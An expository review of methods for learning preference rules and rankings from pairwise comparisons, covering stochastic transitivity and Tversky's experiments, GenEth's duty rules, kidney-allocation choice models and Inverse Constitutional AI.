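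Ranking by totals can easily violate greatest faithfulness. Suppose one alternative ties with all its rivals, and another beats two rivals but loses to a third. The first scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the second ranks higher even though it lost a comparison and the first lost none.

### The order that agrees best with the comparisons

Another approach looks for the order that contradicts the pairwise model as little as possible. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) starts from a function PREF(u, v) between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model recommends placing u above v. The agreement of an order is the sum of PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order places u above v.

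Maximizing agreement is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Trying every order is feasible for a handful of alternatives, but 20 alternatives have more than two quintillion orders. The proof translates cyclic ordering, a problem already known to be hard, into a ranking problem made up of many overlapping three-way cycles. Any order can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, and the hard part is choosing which one to give up in each.

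The problem remains hard even if PREF is only a weighted average of rankings with three levels each, but it becomes easy with two levels. Each ranking is then a yes-or-no classification of single alternatives. Sorting the alternatives by the total weight of their yes answers gives an order that agrees with the stronger side of every comparison, so a weighted vote of rules about single alternatives has no preference cycles.

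For the hard case, Cohen and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

1. For each alternative, subtract the total preference of others over it from its total preference over others.
2. Put the alternative with the highest result in the next place.
3. Remove it, recalculate the results for the rest and repeat.

Apart from how it handles ties, the greedy algorithm is the repeated net flow method that Szeląg and colleagues reject. It can give a different order from net flow calculated once. Suppose x leads y by 0.6, y leads z by 0.4 and z leads x by 0.2. The net flow totals are 0.4 for x and −0.2 for each of the others, so net flow ties y with z. The greedy algorithm places x first, then compares only y with z and puts y second. This order contradicts only the weakest of the three preferences, and no other order does better.

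Recalculating after each removal costs the method its monotonicity. Suppose four alternatives have these leads:

| Comparison | Lead |
|---|---|
| b over a | 0.2 |
| a over d | 0.8 |
| d over b | 0.5 |
| c over b | 0.9 |
| d over c | 1.0 |
| c over a | 1.0 |

The greedy order is c, a, d, b. If a improves against c, so that c's lead over a falls from 1.0 to 0.5, c's total drops below d's and the algorithm removes d first. Since d was the only alternative that a could beat, the new order is d, c, b, a. The improvement has moved a from second place to last. Under net flow, a is third both before and after the change. Greedy ordering can therefore lose the benefit of learning monotone rules.

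Cohen and colleagues prove that the greedy order achieves at least half the agreement of the best order. The results in the first step add up to zero, so the highest is never negative. Each alternative the algorithm places is therefore preferred to the remaining ones at least as strongly, in total, as they are preferred to it, and the algorithm keeps at least half of the weight it removes at each step. The guarantee is tight, since in some graphs the greedy order achieves barely more than half. It is also weak, since taking the better of a random order and its reverse gives the same guarantee. One of the two must agree with at least half the total weight.

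In practice the algorithm does much better. Cohen and colleagues generated 10,000 random preference functions for each size from three to nine alternatives and found the best orders by brute force. An improved version of the greedy algorithm came within about 5% of the optimum. It first sorts the alternatives into groups, putting two together only if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. All the cycles lie inside these groups, and every best order respects the preferences between groups, so only the order within each group remains to be found. In the researchers' web search data, the groups contained fewer than five alternatives on average. In large random graphs, almost all the alternatives fall into one group and the improvement disappears.

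### What the repair costs

The main drawback of net flow is that the order of two alternatives can depend on which others are available, as the majority cycle shows. If only x and y are available, x ranks first. Adding z gives each alternative one win and one loss, so net flow ties all three. If a second alternative with the same values as z is then added, it also loses to y and beats x, which leaves y with two wins and one loss and x with one win and two losses. The ranking now puts y above x, although neither has changed and x still beats y under the rules.

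This makes the ranking harder to explain. A rule about two alternatives justifies one comparison, but an alternative's place in the ranking depends on all its comparisons. No rule about x and y explains why y is above x, because the only rule that applies to them supports the opposite order. A person who wants y to win can also manipulate the ranking by entering more alternatives like z.

One remedy is to compare every alternative with a fixed reference set and add up only those results. Each alternative then has its own score, which doesn't change when new candidates are added. The ranking can still contradict direct comparisons, and it depends on which reference set is used.

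Net flow still never ranks an alternative below one it dominates, and it leaves consistent comparisons unchanged if they are all equally strong. Cohen and colleagues also show that the total error of the final order on a person's comparisons is at most the error of the pairwise model plus the order's disagreement with that model. This is a worst-case bound. If the person's preferences are transitive and the cycles come from mistakes in learning, the repair can correct some of those mistakes.

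### Transitivity when choices vary

People who face the same two options repeatedly don't always choose the same one, so researchers define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. Let P(a, b) be the probability of choosing a over b, and suppose P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 0.5. The three standard conditions differ in what they require of P(a, c). The last column shows the requirement when P(a, b) is 0.7 and P(b, c) is 0.8.

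| Condition | P(a, c) must be at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | The smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c) | 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | The larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c) | 0.8 |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak condition is ordinary transitivity applied to majority choices. If we say that a is at least as good as b whenever P(a, b) ≥ 0.5, this relation is transitive exactly when the condition holds.

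Scoring models with noise usually satisfy the strong condition. In the Bradley–Terry model, each alternative has a positive score s, and P(a, b) = s(a) ÷ [s(a) + s(b)]. The odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 7 to 3 for a over b and 4 to 1 for b over c give odds of 28 to 3 for a over c, a probability of 0.90. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists the Thurstone model, which adds normally distributed noise to the scores, as another that satisfies the strong condition. The condition holds whenever P(a, b) depends only on the difference between two scores and rises with it, because when a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, the difference between a and c is at least as large as the difference between a and b or between b and c.

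### Do people choose transitively?

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in 1954 that people's preferences are unlikely to be transitive when they compare options on several attributes, and Bouyssou and Pirlot still cite this as a reason to study intransitive models. May had many people judge each pair once and counted the cycles. Without repeated choices, the count can't distinguish a stable preference from a mistake.

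In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) lists May's study among seven that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He set out to produce a violation, using the idea that people ignore small differences on the most important attribute. For example, an employer might choose the more intelligent of two candidates if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. This policy can be written as two at-least rules over pairs of candidates. The first requires an IQ lead of more than 3 points. The second allows an IQ deficit of up to 3 points if the candidate is at least as experienced, and this negative threshold makes cycles possible. If three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and experience falls as IQ rises, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

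Tversky tested transitivity with five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 for gamble e. A partly blackened disc showed each probability without numbers, so small differences were hard to see. After a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard students, Tversky invited back the eight who tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between a and e. Each then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks.

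One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged five of the violations statistically significant. One participant, when asked whether choosing this way might lead to intransitivity, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

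These figures don't show how common intransitivity is, because Tversky had selected both the people and the gambles. In a follow-up with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in probability were twice as large.

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution when he tested for violations of transitivity. After their correction, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reversed Iverson and Falmagne's conclusion using a Bayesian comparison of models.

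Regenwetter and colleagues also object to weak stochastic transitivity itself. They describe an adviser who offers to meet a student at whichever of two places is closer. The adviser teaches near A on Mondays, near B on Wednesdays and near C on Fridays, and ranks the places by distance as ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Over time, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the adviser's ranking is transitive every day.

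They propose a different test. If someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, C can be above A only when B is above A or C is above B. The probabilities must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the largest value allowed. A second adviser who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The left side is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain these choices, and neither condition implies the other.

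Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets that combined the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the permitted range, only four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a group passes if half its members have cyclical preferences in one direction and half in the opposite direction, which makes every probability 0.5. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test also assumes people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. Someone who keeps the same ranking for a whole session violates this assumption.

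Data from individuals support transitivity less well. The student described above chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and a over e in 15%, so the left side of the inequality is 1.15. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications in *Violations of transitive preference*. They report that earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. In their own analysis, a model that predicts intransitive choices fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom predictions were possible.

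Researchers disagree on whether Tversky's original result has been replicated. Ranyard and colleagues list several successful replications, while *Risky decision making* cites three studies that did not find his pattern. Part of the disagreement comes from how they treat inconclusive data. Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, as *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that transitivity holds. The paper develops a test that can confirm weak stochastic transitivity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) measures the degree of inconsistency instead of giving a pass or fail. The 26 people it analyzes include eight of Tversky's participants, and it classes 9 of the 26 as fully consistent.

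The evidence suggests that a minority of people choose intransitively between gambles designed to provoke intransitivity. It gives little reason to expect frequent cycles when the differences between options are large and easy to see.

### Should a model be transitive?

The usual practical argument for transitivity is that cyclical preferences expose a person to the money pump and leave no best option within the cycle. The adviser's case adds another reason, which is that cycles in pooled data can mean the model lacks a relevant attribute, such as where the adviser is teaching that day. Reproducing the cycle would hide this omission, while a model that includes the location can be transitive and also predict each day's choice. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Mazzucchi, Linzey and Bruning also treat cycles as a warning sign, looking for them in experts' judgments to check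 how reliable the experts are.

On the other side, some sensible aims are intransitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, build an experiment on the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who prefers whichever lottery is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclical preferences, without having made any mistake. Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. A defender of transitivity can reply that all three lotteries pay 5 on average, so a person who cares about the money should be indifferent. That reply doesn't apply to someone who only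 needs to beat the holder of another lottery.

Tversky's employer can also be defended: if IQ scores are unreliable, it is reasonable to ignore a difference of 3 points and decide by experience. The cycle arises because the rule ignores a 3-point difference but lets a 4-point difference settle the choice. The employer could instead give IQ gradually more weight as the difference grows, but by Tversky's theorem this wouldn't guarantee transitivity unless it were equivalent to giving each candidate a score and comparing the scores. The employer would then have to count even a one-point difference, despite knowing that it may be pure measurement error.

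The choice therefore depends on what the model is for. If it has to predict how a person will decide between two options, forcing it to be transitive can make it wrong about the people Tversky studied. If it has to rank applicants or pick one answer, someone must resolve any cycles. A scoring model resolves them during learning, when the designer can measure how many of the person's comparisons it contradicts. A pairwise model leaves them visible until the ranking step, so an analyst can show the person a cycle and ask which judgment to give up.

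## Rules learned from people's moral judgments

Researchers have used both pairwise models and scoring models to learn moral judgments. GenEth, a program from 2014, learned at-least rules about which of two actions is ethically preferable, and its published rules are not transitive. A method from 2026 fits a score to each person's choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Its models are always transitive but not always monotone. Both methods learn from people's answers, and a person may answer the same question differently on another day.

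### Duties as criteria

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe each action by how much it satisfies or violates certain duties. The degrees are whole numbers, positive for satisfaction and negative for violation, so each duty is a criterion. An ethicist decides which of two actions is preferable, and for each duty the program records the preferred action's degree minus the other action's.

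In the main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The car's duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

| What the driver is doing | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
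| Drifting in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Braking for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Speeding heavily for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

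Reversing the signs in a row gives a counterexample, because the rejected action is not preferable to the chosen one.

GenEth learns from these cases by inductive logic programming, a family of methods that build logical rules from examples and counterexamples. Its procedure is a form of sequential covering in which each rule starts with the lowest possible bounds, and the program raises them until the rule covers no counterexamples. The six cases produce five rules, which Anderson and Anderson together call a principle. Action a is preferable to action b if at least one of these holds:

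1. a is ahead by at least 1 on staying in lane.
2. a is ahead by at least 1 on preventing collisions.
3. a is ahead by at least 1 on preventing harm.
4. a is ahead by at least 1 on the speed limit and behind by at most 1 on preventing harm.
5. a is behind by at most 1 on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

These are at-least rules over pairs, so the principle is monotone, but it leaves some important conflicts undecided. Suppose the car can avoid hitting a person only by leaving its lane. Swerving is preferable under rule 3 because it is better at preventing harm, but staying is preferable under rule 1 because it is better for lane-keeping, so the two actions are tied, however serious the harm. None of the six cases involves a conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm, so none required the program to raise the bounds in rule 1. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases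 to refine the principle, and a single case of this kind would remove the tie.

### Are the duty rules transitive?

Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation, which sorts actions into ranked groups of equally preferable ones. But their algorithm only ensures that the rules cover every positive case and no counterexample. It doesn't check for transitivity, and their principle for driving is not transitive.

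This happens because rule 5 has negative thresholds, which allow a deficit of 1. If three actions differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy, with degrees of −1, 0 and 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third is strictly preferable to the first. No ranking that sorts actions into groups of equals can reproduce these comparisons.

The driving dilemma has only two actions, so the problem can't arise. It could arise if the car had a third option, such as sounding an alarm. Anderson and Anderson do propose using principles to sort longer lists of actions.

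The failure is limited to ties. With whole-number degrees, a is strictly preferable to b exactly when three conditions hold:

- a is at least as good as b on collisions, lane and harm.
- a is at least as good on the speed limit, or ahead by at least 2 on harm.
- a is ahead by at least 2 on lane, autonomy, speed limit or harm.

If a meets these conditions against b, and b meets them against c, then a meets them against c. The first two conditions carry over directly. For the third, a lead of 2 on lane or harm in one comparison can't be cancelled by the other, because the first condition allows no deficit on either duty. A lead of 2 on the speed limit can be cancelled only if the other comparison has a lead of 2 on harm, which then satisfies the third condition by itself. A lead on autonomy can be cancelled only if the other comparison has a lead of 2 on one of the other three duties. Strict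 preference is therefore transitive and has no cycles, so the car can always find an action that no other beats.

The negative thresholds come from GenEth's bias toward general rules. From the first case alone, the program learns that an action is preferable if it is at most 1 behind on autonomy, although the preferable action in the only example is 2 ahead. The counterexample is at −2, so a bound of −1 is enough to exclude it.

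A weighted sum with weights of 2 for the lane and harm duties and 1 for the others also fits all six cases, so they don't require an intransitive model. Anderson and Anderson had already proved that linear weights cannot capture some relationships between duties, which is one reason they chose logical rules. In this example, though, the weighted sum would have been transitive, and the car would also have swerved if the harm was serious enough.

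### The test with ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. No more than two ethicists differed from the program on any question. The most disputed domain was treatment refusal, where a health worker must decide whether to accept a patient's decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

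The 88% agreement rate overstates how well the rules handle new cases. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the rules reproduce by construction. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Agreement on the training cases still shows that other ethicists mostly share the judgments behind the rules, which matters for a system meant to follow a consensus.

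Anderson and Anderson believe rewording the questions to bring out their ethical features would improve the result. But the rewording would also reveal to the ethicists which duties the program takes into account, so higher agreement would be weaker evidence.

GenEth treats contradictions as a sign of missing information. If an ethicist judges two cases with identical degrees in opposite ways, the program prompts the ethicist to add another duty or widen the range of degrees. This works when an expert is available to answer, but the kidney studies had to use hundreds of choices that nobody had explained.

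### Five axioms for choices between patients

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, want a model to reach decisions the way a person does. They draw on interviews about kidney allocation from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The interviewers asked people which patient attributes should matter, then had them explain their choices in three difficult comparisons. Some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others simply counted the attributes that favoured each patient.

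The model has two stages to match. A learned function first converts each attribute value into points, and a fixed rule then combines the points. Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five axioms about P(a, b), the probability that a person chooses a over b:

1. **Complementarity.** P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), so the order of presentation doesn't matter.
2. **Weak transitivity.** There is a continuous function f such that P(a, c) = f(P(a, b), P(b, c)) for all a, b and c.
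3. **Codomain span.** For every alternative a and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, some alternative b has P(a, b) = p.
4. **Noninteractive compositionality.** Suppose b and c each differ from a in one attribute, and not the same one, while d combines both changes. Then P(a, b) and P(a, c) determine P(a, d).
5. **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** Axiom 4 holds for changes to attributes outside a chosen set, called the context.

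Axiom 2 is not the weak stochastic transitivity of the choice experiments, which requires only that majority choices form no cycle. Theorem 3.4 gives the consequences of the axioms in four parts:

1. If axiom 1 holds and the alternatives are countable, there are functions g and h such that P(a, b) = h(g(a) − g(b)).
2. If axioms 1 to 3 hold, then P(a, b) = σ(g(a) − g(b)), where σ is continuous, rises strictly from 0 to 1 and is symmetric around 1/2.
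3. If axiom 4 holds as well, g is a sum of separate functions of the attributes, g(a) = g₁(a₁) + … + gₙ(aₙ).
4. If axiom 5 replaces axiom 4, g is still a sum, but each gᵢ can depend on the values of the context attributes.

The third part gives an additive model with random choice. The fourth allows, for example, one set of points for patients with dependents and another for patients without.

### Why complementarity guarantees so little

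The numbers that the first part of the theorem assigns to alternatives need not be meaningful scores, because h can be any function that satisfies complementarity. Cousins and colleagues prove this part by assigning each alternative its own power of 2. The difference between two of these powers identifies the pair, so h can be defined to give the right probability for each pair.

Suppose a person prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, each with a probability of 0.9. Let g be 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 4 for scissors. The differences in g are 1 for paper over rock, 2 for scissors over paper and 3 for scissors over rock. Setting h(1) = 0.9, h(2) = 0.9 and h(3) = 0.1 reproduces the cycle exactly. A larger g doesn't mean a better alternative, because h both rises and falls. Like the unrestricted decomposable model, this form fits any preferences, and Cousins and colleagues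 acknowledge that it may be intransitive.

### How three axioms produce a score

Weak transitivity alone doesn't rule out the cycle either. The rock-paper-scissors preferences satisfy axiom 2 with f(0.9, 0.9) = 0.1, f(0.1, 0.1) = 0.9 and f(0.9, 0.1) = f(0.1, 0.9) = 0.5. Combining 0.5 with any probability leaves that probability unchanged. These values are consistent, and a continuous function can pass through all of them. The example lacks codomain span, since only three probabilities occur.

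Once axiom 3 supplies every probability between 0 and 1, f has to behave like addition:

- Combining p with 1/2 gives p, because P(b, b) = 1/2.
- Combining p with 1 − p gives 1/2, because the chain returns to its starting point.
- In a chain of three comparisons, it doesn't matter whether f combines the first two or the last two first, because both routes give the probability for the whole chain.

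A continuous operation on an interval with these properties is always ordinary addition on some other scale. In other words, there is an increasing function φ with φ(f(p, q)) = φ(p) + φ(q). We can now pick any alternative r as a reference and define g(a) = φ(P(a, r)). Then

φ(P(a, b)) = φ(P(a, r)) + φ(P(r, b)) = g(a) − g(b)

The last step uses complementarity, which makes φ(P(r, b)) equal to −g(b). The inverse of φ is the theorem's σ. A person who satisfies the three axioms therefore chooses a over b at least half the time exactly when g(a) ≥ g(b).

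Cousins and colleagues write that weak transitivity (axiom 2) does not assume that preferences are transitive overall or come from a single underlying utility. That is correct for axiom 2 alone, as rock-paper-scissors shows, but axioms 1 to 3 together imply both properties, and even strong stochastic transitivity. Cousins and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiment as a reason to adopt weaker axioms than the classical ones, but a person who makes the cyclical choices Tversky found cannot satisfy all three axioms.

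The axioms don't determine the shape of σ. It can be the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model, or the cumulative normal distribution, as in the Thurstone model. Another theorem in the paper shows that σ must be logistic if Luce's choice axiom is added. This axiom requires that adding more options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b.

The kidney studies cannot satisfy axiom 3. The first study describes patients by four attributes with three values each, so there are only 81 possible patients and a finite number of probabilities. Only the first part of the theorem applies directly. The fitted models are transitive because their designers gave each patient a score, not because the participants' choices meet the axioms.

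### Fitting the kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had collected the choices for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. In Study One, the patients differed in number of child dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

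Cousins and colleagues used answers from 15 participants from Study One, who averaged about 383 answers each, and 40 from Study Two, who averaged about 330. They trained a separate model for each person on a random 70% of that person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times.

The paper's learned rules come from a numerical optimizer, which chooses the points for each attribute value to minimize a measure of prediction error. The points are constrained to only rise or only fall along each attribute. For the real participants, the method also selects one context attribute by testing each candidate on held-out training data. Unlike classical rule induction, the method does not search for conditions or count the examples that a rule covers. A threshold appears as a jump between two flat stretches in the resulting graph, and a reader has to recognize it and put it into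 words.

The researchers also simulated five deciders with known rules and generated 1,000 comparisons for each. One decider, for example, looks first at whether a patient has dependents, then at life gained, then at waiting time. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy loss | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
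| Two-stage, hinge loss | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.08) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |
| Random forest | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.08) |

On the real data, the two-stage model is at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, well within one standard deviation. Its lead over the additive model is also within one standard deviation, and only the decision tree is clearly worse. Logistic regression here uses a weighted sum of the differences between two patients, and it predicts these participants' judgments about as well as a model with thresholds and context. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to believe that the participants used thresholds.

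The case for the two-stage model rests more on its graphs than on its accuracy. For one participant, P4, it predicted 78% of choices and logistic regression predicted 76%, again a difference smaller than the standard deviations. The graphs show that dependents and alcohol mattered most to P4 and past crimes hardly at all. Going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression found only which attributes mattered. The patterns in the graphs are plausible, but P4 would have to confirm them. Cousins and colleagues agree that they still need to test with users how readable their models are.

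On simulated deciders, whose true rules are known, the two-stage model recovered the thresholds. It was more accurate than logistic regression and a small neural network on four of the five deciders. The exception was the decider who counts how many attributes favour each patient. This majority comparison can produce cycles, so no score can reproduce it exactly.

Another simulated decider breaks axiom 2. It scores two patients at a time, giving one point to the patient who would gain more life, one to each patient with dependents and one to each patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference between their scores. Suppose three patients have all waited less than six years. Xavier has dependents but would gain the least life, while Yara and Zoe have no dependents and Zoe would gain the most life. Xavier ties with both Yara and Zoe, so the decider picks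 Xavier over either of them with a probability of 0.5, but it picks Zoe over Yara with a probability of 0.84. Under axiom 2, because Xavier ties with Zoe, the decider should also pick Xavier over Yara with a probability of 0.84. Although this decider violates the axiom, the two-stage model still predicted its choices best, with an accuracy of 76% against 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree.

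### Monotone in each context, but not between contexts

If no attribute serves as context, the two-stage model is monotone as long as each function rises in the right direction, because a sum of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing. With a context attribute, this no longer follows. Suppose a model gives 3 points for having a dependent, and life gained counts only for patients without dependents, as it did for P4:

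| | 1 decade gained | 2 decades gained | 3 decades gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependents | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| One dependent | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Every function in this model is nondecreasing. More life gained never lowers a score within either row, and a dependent is worth 3 points. But having a dependent lowers the score of a patient who would gain three decades from 4 to 3, while it raises the priority of a patient who would gain one or two. This reversal violates the cancellation property, so no set of at-least rules can describe the model, although it is still transitive.

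The fitting procedure of Cousins and colleagues makes such reversals less likely by penalizing large differences between the functions for different contexts, but it can't exclude them. The stated constraint lets each function either rise or fall and doesn't require the same direction in every context. Life gained could therefore count in favour of patients without dependents and against patients with them.

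An analyst can check by hand whether a finished model is monotonic. When the context attribute improves by one step, the patient gains the points for that step but may lose points on other attributes. The step is safe if the gain is at least the sum of the largest possible losses on those attributes. In the example, the gain is 3 and the largest loss is 4, so the step fails this test. Alternatively, the optimizer could enforce monotonicity during fitting. In Study One, 54 linear inequalities would be enough, because the context attribute has two steps and the other three attributes have 27 combinations of values.

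Whether to enforce these constraints is a moral question as well as a technical one. If a person believes that dependents should matter less when a transplant would add decades of life, a monotonicity constraint would change the model only where it counts having dependents against a patient. The person can then say whether they intended that.

### How often people reverse their own answers

A model that learns from choices also needs those choices to be reasonably stable. Boerstler and colleagues tested this stability by repeating six of the 60 questions in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and attributes to make the repeated questions harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

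When nearly everyone agreed on a question, individuals also gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three disputed questions in Study Two, they gave their own less frequent answer 12% to 14% of the time. Pairs of answers conflict even more often, because if someone gives the less frequent answer 14% of the time, about a quarter of all pairs of their answers disagree. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions.

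Boerstler and colleagues estimated how each person weighted the attributes and found that answers to disputed questions were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. Closeness seems to explain the changes better than haste or the number of differences between the patients. On one disputed question, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds), and one of the most stable questions involved patients who differed on all five attributes.

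That analysis is partly circular, because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the scores. If someone alternates between two patients, those patients' estimated scores move closer together. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the scores only from questions that were not repeated. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, and again found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time.

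A score with random noise predicts this pattern, since options with similar scores are each chosen with probability near one half. But it assumes that the scores stay the same, which may not be true. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 74%. Much of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even the session models of a simulated decider who followed fixed rules perfectly agreed only 88% of the time. The remaining gap of about eight points suggests that people changed how they decided or that their answers were noisy.

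Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. In Study Two, people gave their usual answer to the repeated questions 93% of the time on average. Half of those questions were chosen to be easy and half to be hard, so the figure is only a rough guide to how consistently people would answer the random pairs that Cousins and colleagues used. Still, it suggests that a model with 90% accuracy has little room to improve, which may be why logistic regression and the two-stage model are so hard to tell apart.

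Keswani and colleagues measured how instability affects prediction by comparing people who were stable in both their repeated answers and their session models with people who were unstable in both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions separated them from the training data.

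Stable participants also changed, relying more and more over the sessions on the attribute they considered most important. They may have settled on a view after seeing many cases, or they may have grown tired and started to ignore the other attributes. A model should give more weight to their latest answers in the first case and to their earlier ones in the second. Both explanations fit the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

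## Rules drawn from comparisons of language-model answers

A program can't check a rule such as "prefer the more polite answer" against a threshold, so when the alternatives are texts, a language model judges whether the rule holds. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of rules still doesn't settle every choice, because it doesn't specify what to do when rules conflict. In their tests, a judge that read a learned list of rules before choosing between two answers agreed with a majority vote of the same rules on only 73% of pairs.

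The guarantees depend on whether the judge assesses one answer at a time, which gives a scoring model, or compares two, which gives a pairwise model. They also depend on how the program combines the judge's verdicts.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model gives feedback on answers according to principles that people have written. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from existing comparisons and looks for principles that would reproduce them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

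1. A language model sees two answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it.
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each comparison and votes for the first answer, the second answer or neither.
5. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few.

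Some classical rule learners use the same measure as step 5. But sequential covering sets aside the examples that earlier rules explain. This method scores every principle separately, so several principles on the final list may explain the same comparisons. The later method *CDRRM* (2026) tests rules together. It derives a set of rules by contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one, and keeps the set only if a language model that follows it picks the preferred answer.

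A judge applies the finished list, or constitution, by reading it along with two new answers and picking one. This pairwise model does not guarantee transitivity or monotonicity.

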